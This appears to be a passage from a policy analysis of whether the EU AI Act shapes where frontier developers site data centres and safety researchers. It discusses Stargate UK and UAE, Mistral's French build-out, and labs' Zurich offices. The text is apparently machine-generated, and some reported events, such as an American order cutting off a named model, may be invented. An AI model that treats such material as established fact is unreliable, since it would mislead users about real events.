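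Developers are thus willing to pay extra to avoid waiting. If a permit delayed each training run by a year, developers might well move a site, but neither the EU nor Britain requires one. Some governments do restrict data centres themselves. A Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium on them in October, according to a headline in DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. A moratorium would stop new construction there however safe the models were.

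A developer often does not choose where its models are trained. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Anthropic, for example, can train only where Amazon or another supplier has built data centers, and a supplier with thousands of customers has little reason to choose sites to suit one developer's duties under the AI Act.

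Few companies can afford to build at this scale, but money seems to matter less in the choice between countries. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier computing. Chip supply matters more for sites abroad, since the United States restricts exports of the best AI chips. A country with light AI rules and cheap electricity may still need US permission to equip a data centre with them.

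### OpenAI pauses Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and the data centre company Nscale. It planned to install 8,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). The site was probably never going to train OpenAI's largest models. Even if each chip were as powerful as three H100s, the first 8,000 would have had less than 2 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. One purpose of the project was to let organisations process sensitive data within Britain, according to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*.

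On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It said it would go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). The complaint about regulation concerned copyright in particular, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. AI safety rules do not seem to have been a factor, which is unsurprising because the UK has no frontier AI statute.

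The timing gives the copyright complaint some support. British copyright law did not change between September and April, but in March the government stopped backing an exception for commercial training. However, OpenAI could have trained its models in Texas and used the British chips only to serve customers.

British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, but the Iran war, which began in February 2026, may have worsened the outlook. OpenAI's finances had also changed, and Bloomberg linked the pause to an effort to rein in spending before a stock market listing. OpenAI's commitment may have been weak from the start, since the Guardian found that the company had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

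OpenAI does not seem to have restarted the project by early December. In the statement announcing the pause, it called London "our largest international research hub". So OpenAI was holding back chips from Britain while keeping a large group of researchers there, though the same laws applied to both.

Another British project shows more directly why electricity matters. Microsoft was to be the main tenant of Nscale's £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, which is separate from Stargate UK. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026, after the expected date for grid power had slipped to the 2030s. Nscale says it is still committed to the site. Frontier developers replace their chips every few years, so a connection in the 2030s would be too late for any model they are planning now.

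### Stargate in the Gulf

OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi, Stargate UAE, is much larger. It is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The campus builds on an agreement between the two governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The United Arab Emirates got access to American chips. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

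The UAE's light AI regulation may have appealed to OpenAI, but the project has other explanations. The country has energy, land and a government eager to spend. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion in November, when OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi. The project also needed American export licences, which reportedly allow 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

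The campus may not be mainly for training either. The chairman of Oracle, a partner in the project, said the first phase would have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. He was describing capacity to run models for customers, although the same chips could train them.

Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Because of the war, officials now expect to spread the project's later phases over several locations, possibly with some facilities underground, according to people who spoke to Reuters. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

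Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed no working capacity on 18 November. It projected 200 megawatts for December 2026 and 1 gigawatt for January 2028, but the satellite image behind that estimate was a year old. At full size, the first phase would have about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has today. It could then be a serious training site, and lighter home rules would govern any model that OpenAI used only there, although American export controls would still apply.

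### Mistral builds inside the EU

Mistral, the leading French developer, is installing chips in France, where the AI Act applies. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for 13,800 Nvidia GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. This was the company's first debt financing, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). The law firm Linklaters, which advised the banks, says the site will be used to train Mistral's models and those of its customers.

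Mistral also announced a €1.2 billion site in Sweden, which will start at 23 megawatts. heise online's *European AI Autonomy* quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that building in Europe would keep "AI innovation and autonomy" there. On 11 August 2026, nine days after the Commission gained its powers to enforce the model rules, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* set a target of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

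Mistral's investment does not show that complying with the Act is cheap, because Mistral sells in Europe and would have to comply wherever it trained its models. Its founders also started the company in Paris in April 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and they lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models instead of leaving.

Mistral's customers have a stronger reason to want the chips in Europe. In August, five large organisations, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the shipping company CMA CGM, agreed to buy computing capacity that Mistral had not yet built, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American order that cut off Claude Fable 5 two months earlier may have increased their interest in a European supplier, though Mistral had begun building before the order.

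The French state has helped too. The public investment bank Bpifrance was among the lenders, and the Caisse des Dépôts, another public institution, was one of the five buyers. Mistral has also urged France to reserve cheap electricity for European AI firms (Chang, 2026, *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*). It argued that American companies could otherwise buy French power and use it to sell AI services at much higher prices. This argument makes sense only if American companies want to run AI in France despite the Act.

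Microsoft wants computing capacity in Europe. *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (La Clé Publique, 2026) reports that in July Microsoft committed to use part of Mistral's infrastructure in a deal worth several billion dollars. Three months later it left Loughton, England. If light AI rules determined where Microsoft rents computing power, it should have preferred Britain.

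By September, Mistral had raised another €3 billion to expand (Uffindell 2026, *Mistral AI Raises €3bn for Sovereign AI*). Its first deployment is already running, and the target is 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027, according to an NVIDIA blog post. But the new site near Paris will have 44 megawatts, under 4 percent of the power at Colossus 2, and even the 2030 target is lower than what Colossus 2 draws now.

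### Where the researchers work

Frontier labs concentrate their research staff in fewer places than their chips, and mostly in different ones. Companies rarely publish headcounts by team, so the last column of this table is approximate.

| Developer | Headquarters | Main research offices in Europe | Safety and alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | London, Zurich | Mostly San Francisco |
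| Anthropic | San Francisco | London, Zurich | Mostly San Francisco, some in Europe |
| Google DeepMind | London | London, Zurich, Paris | London and the San Francisco area |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Paris, London | Mostly the United States |
| Mistral | Paris | Paris, London | No large separate team in public view |

Where the founders were based explains the location of the labs' headquarters better than any AI law does. Google DeepMind started in London in 2010, OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015 and Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021, all before either city had rules for frontier models.

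Independent safety organisations also cluster around San Francisco and London. Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, has METR, which measures how well models work without human help, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be working against their developers. The Center for AI Safety is in San Francisco. London has Apollo Research and GovAI. Smaller groups elsewhere include SaferAI in Paris and LawZero in Montreal, which Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025.

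### Why OpenAI and Anthropic went to Zurich

Zurich is close to the EU but outside it, and Switzerland has no equivalent of the AI Act. The city would be an obvious choice for laboratories that wanted to employ Europeans without coming under EU law. OpenAI announced an office there in late 2024, and on 13 February 2025 Anthropic named Neil Houlsby to lead its own Zurich office (Davies, 2025).

Anthropic said it chose Zurich for the talent there. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called the city "a global center of excellence for AI research" in an announcement carried by the regional investment agency, Greater Zurich Area. Houlsby's team was to work on technical problems in safe and responsible AI, so some safety research went to Zurich.

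The hiring supports that explanation, because employers were competing for a small group of people who already lived there. Houlsby came from Google DeepMind and had lived in the region for over ten years, according to Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich*. OpenAI staffed its Zurich office with three Google DeepMind researchers, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Hires Ex-Google AI Expert to Lead New Swiss Office*. Meta hired all three in June 2025. Google had opened a machine learning research group in Zurich in 2016, five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

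If Apollo is right that the Act can cover an unreleased model when employees in the EU use it, labs have a legal reason to put researchers in Zurich rather than Dublin, because using the model in Zurich would not trigger that rule. Anthropic's main European research offices, in London and Zurich, are outside the EU, which fits this motive. But Apollo published its argument after the Zurich office had opened, and both cities already had many AI researchers.

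Paris would make a useful comparison with Zurich because it also has a strong AI research community. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept researchers who work on unreleased models out of Paris while adding them in Zurich, it would look more likely that they were avoiding the Act. Neither company publishes the staffing figures that would show this.

Anthropic still listed its Zurich office among its European locations in May 2026. A year earlier, the company had described the office as "small" and "research-focused" (Anthropic), whereas its new London office has room for 800 people. Growth on that scale in Zurich would be stronger evidence that companies value being just outside the EU.

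Visa rules also affect where companies hire. In September 2025, the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to bring in skilled foreigners. The fee gave American labs a reason to employ foreign researchers abroad. It came a month after the AI Act's model rules took effect, so any increase in hiring in London or Zurich that autumn could have been due to the fee rather than the AI Act.

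### Before and after the AI Act

If the Act drove laboratories away, they should have cut their European plans or moved them to Britain and Switzerland around the Act's main dates. The table lists what companies did after each date.

| Stage of the AI Act | What companies did next |
|---|---|
| Entry into force, August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic set up research offices in Zurich |
| Model rules, August 2025 | Anthropic expanded in Dublin and London and opened offices in Paris, Munich and Milan; OpenAI announced and then paused Stargate UK; Mistral financed its site near Paris |
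| Enforcement, August 2026 | Mistral set its 1-gigawatt target; Microsoft left Loughton; OpenAI signed more agreements in Abu Dhabi |

Only the Zurich entry looks like an attempt to avoid EU rules, and the evidence on hiring offers a better explanation. Anthropic grew quickly inside the EU after the model rules took effect. In September 2025 it announced more than 100 new jobs in Dublin and London (Anthropic). By May 2026 it had six European offices, four of them in the EU, including a new one in Milan (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to triple its international workforce to meet demand (Reuters, *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office*, 2026).

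In March 2026 Anthropic announced another 200 jobs in Dublin, in sales, engineering and finance. It cited demand from businesses, and its annualised revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown elevenfold in a year, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026). The growth shows that the Act has not made Europe unprofitable, but not what would happen under a strict rule on research done in Europe, since researchers, unlike sales staff, don't have to be near customers.

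The Act's dates are also only a rough guide to its effect. The Commission proposed it in 2021 and the EU agreed its main terms in 2023, so a company that wanted to avoid the model rules could have changed its plans long before August 2025. Four months of enforcement is also too short a time to affect data centres that take years to plan.

### What a proper test would need

To test well whether regulation changes where developers train models and employ safety staff, researchers would need a rule that covers work done in a particular place, such as a permit requirement for training. The rule would have to take effect suddenly and apply to some developers but not to similar ones. Researchers would then compare where the two groups did this work before and after the rule took effect. They would need records of training runs and of staff by team, which companies treat as secret.

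Greenstone could do something similar for American factories because he could compare many plants in counties under different rules. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which share suppliers and copy one another's plans. The AI Act is also unsuitable for the test, because its clearest duties depend on sales and so give developers no reason to move.

Where a few companies build their training sites is only weak evidence of whether the Act affects their choices. Suppose that, without any effect from the Act, each of five developers has a 90 percent chance of putting its next big training site outside the EU for reasons such as electricity. All five would then do so 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If the Act raised each developer's chance to 99 percent, all five would do so 95 percent of the time. Seeing all five build outside the EU should therefore raise the odds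 that the Act had this effect by a factor of only 1.6. The factor would be even smaller if the developers were influencing one another.

The EU had so little frontier computing before the Act that there was hardly any to lose. Studying smaller AI companies would provide more cases, but their choices might not resemble those of a company that needs a gigawatt of power. Internal documents could show why a lab chose a site, just as the Getty case showed what Stability's staff knew about their training data. Because these decisions are so rare, such documents may be more useful than statistics.

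### Do safety researchers follow labs, regulators or funders?

Safety researchers seem to stay closest to the laboratories, partly because the laboratories employ many of them. Outside groups also benefit from being nearby. A researcher in Lisbon or Nairobi can test a released model through its API, but studying an unreleased model, or one without its usual safeguards, depends on the developer's trust. Outside groups can more easily earn that trust, and recruit former laboratory employees, in Berkeley or London.

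The San Francisco cluster, however, is older than the laboratories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI, started in Atlanta in 2000 under another name and moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, ten years before OpenAI was founded. The region then had many programmers and wealthy donors but no frontier AI developer or AI regulator.

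Regulators have mostly gone to where the labs are. The EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022, and Britain's safety institute announced one there in 2024. Strict law has not made Brussels Europe's main centre for safety research. Its AI organisations work largely on policy, and London has far more technical safety research under much lighter rules. Some of that research is done at the British institute, which attracts researchers with jobs and access to models, not through regulation.

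The influence of funders on where safety researchers work is harder to separate from that of the laboratories. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is based in San Francisco, so researchers there are close to both. But the British institute's Alignment Project has funded work in eight countries without requiring recipients to move to London.

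If a laboratory moved its model development to another country, it would be possible to see whether its safety team went too, but no major developer has yet done this. Counting safety papers by country would be less informative and would not settle the question, because papers list their authors' employers but not why the authors live where they do, and laboratories leave some of their safety work unpublished.

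If Google DeepMind moved frontier model development from London to California, some of its safety researchers could keep working from London by using the models remotely. Their access would then depend on the American government, which showed in June 2026 that it could cut off a lab's foreign staff within hours.
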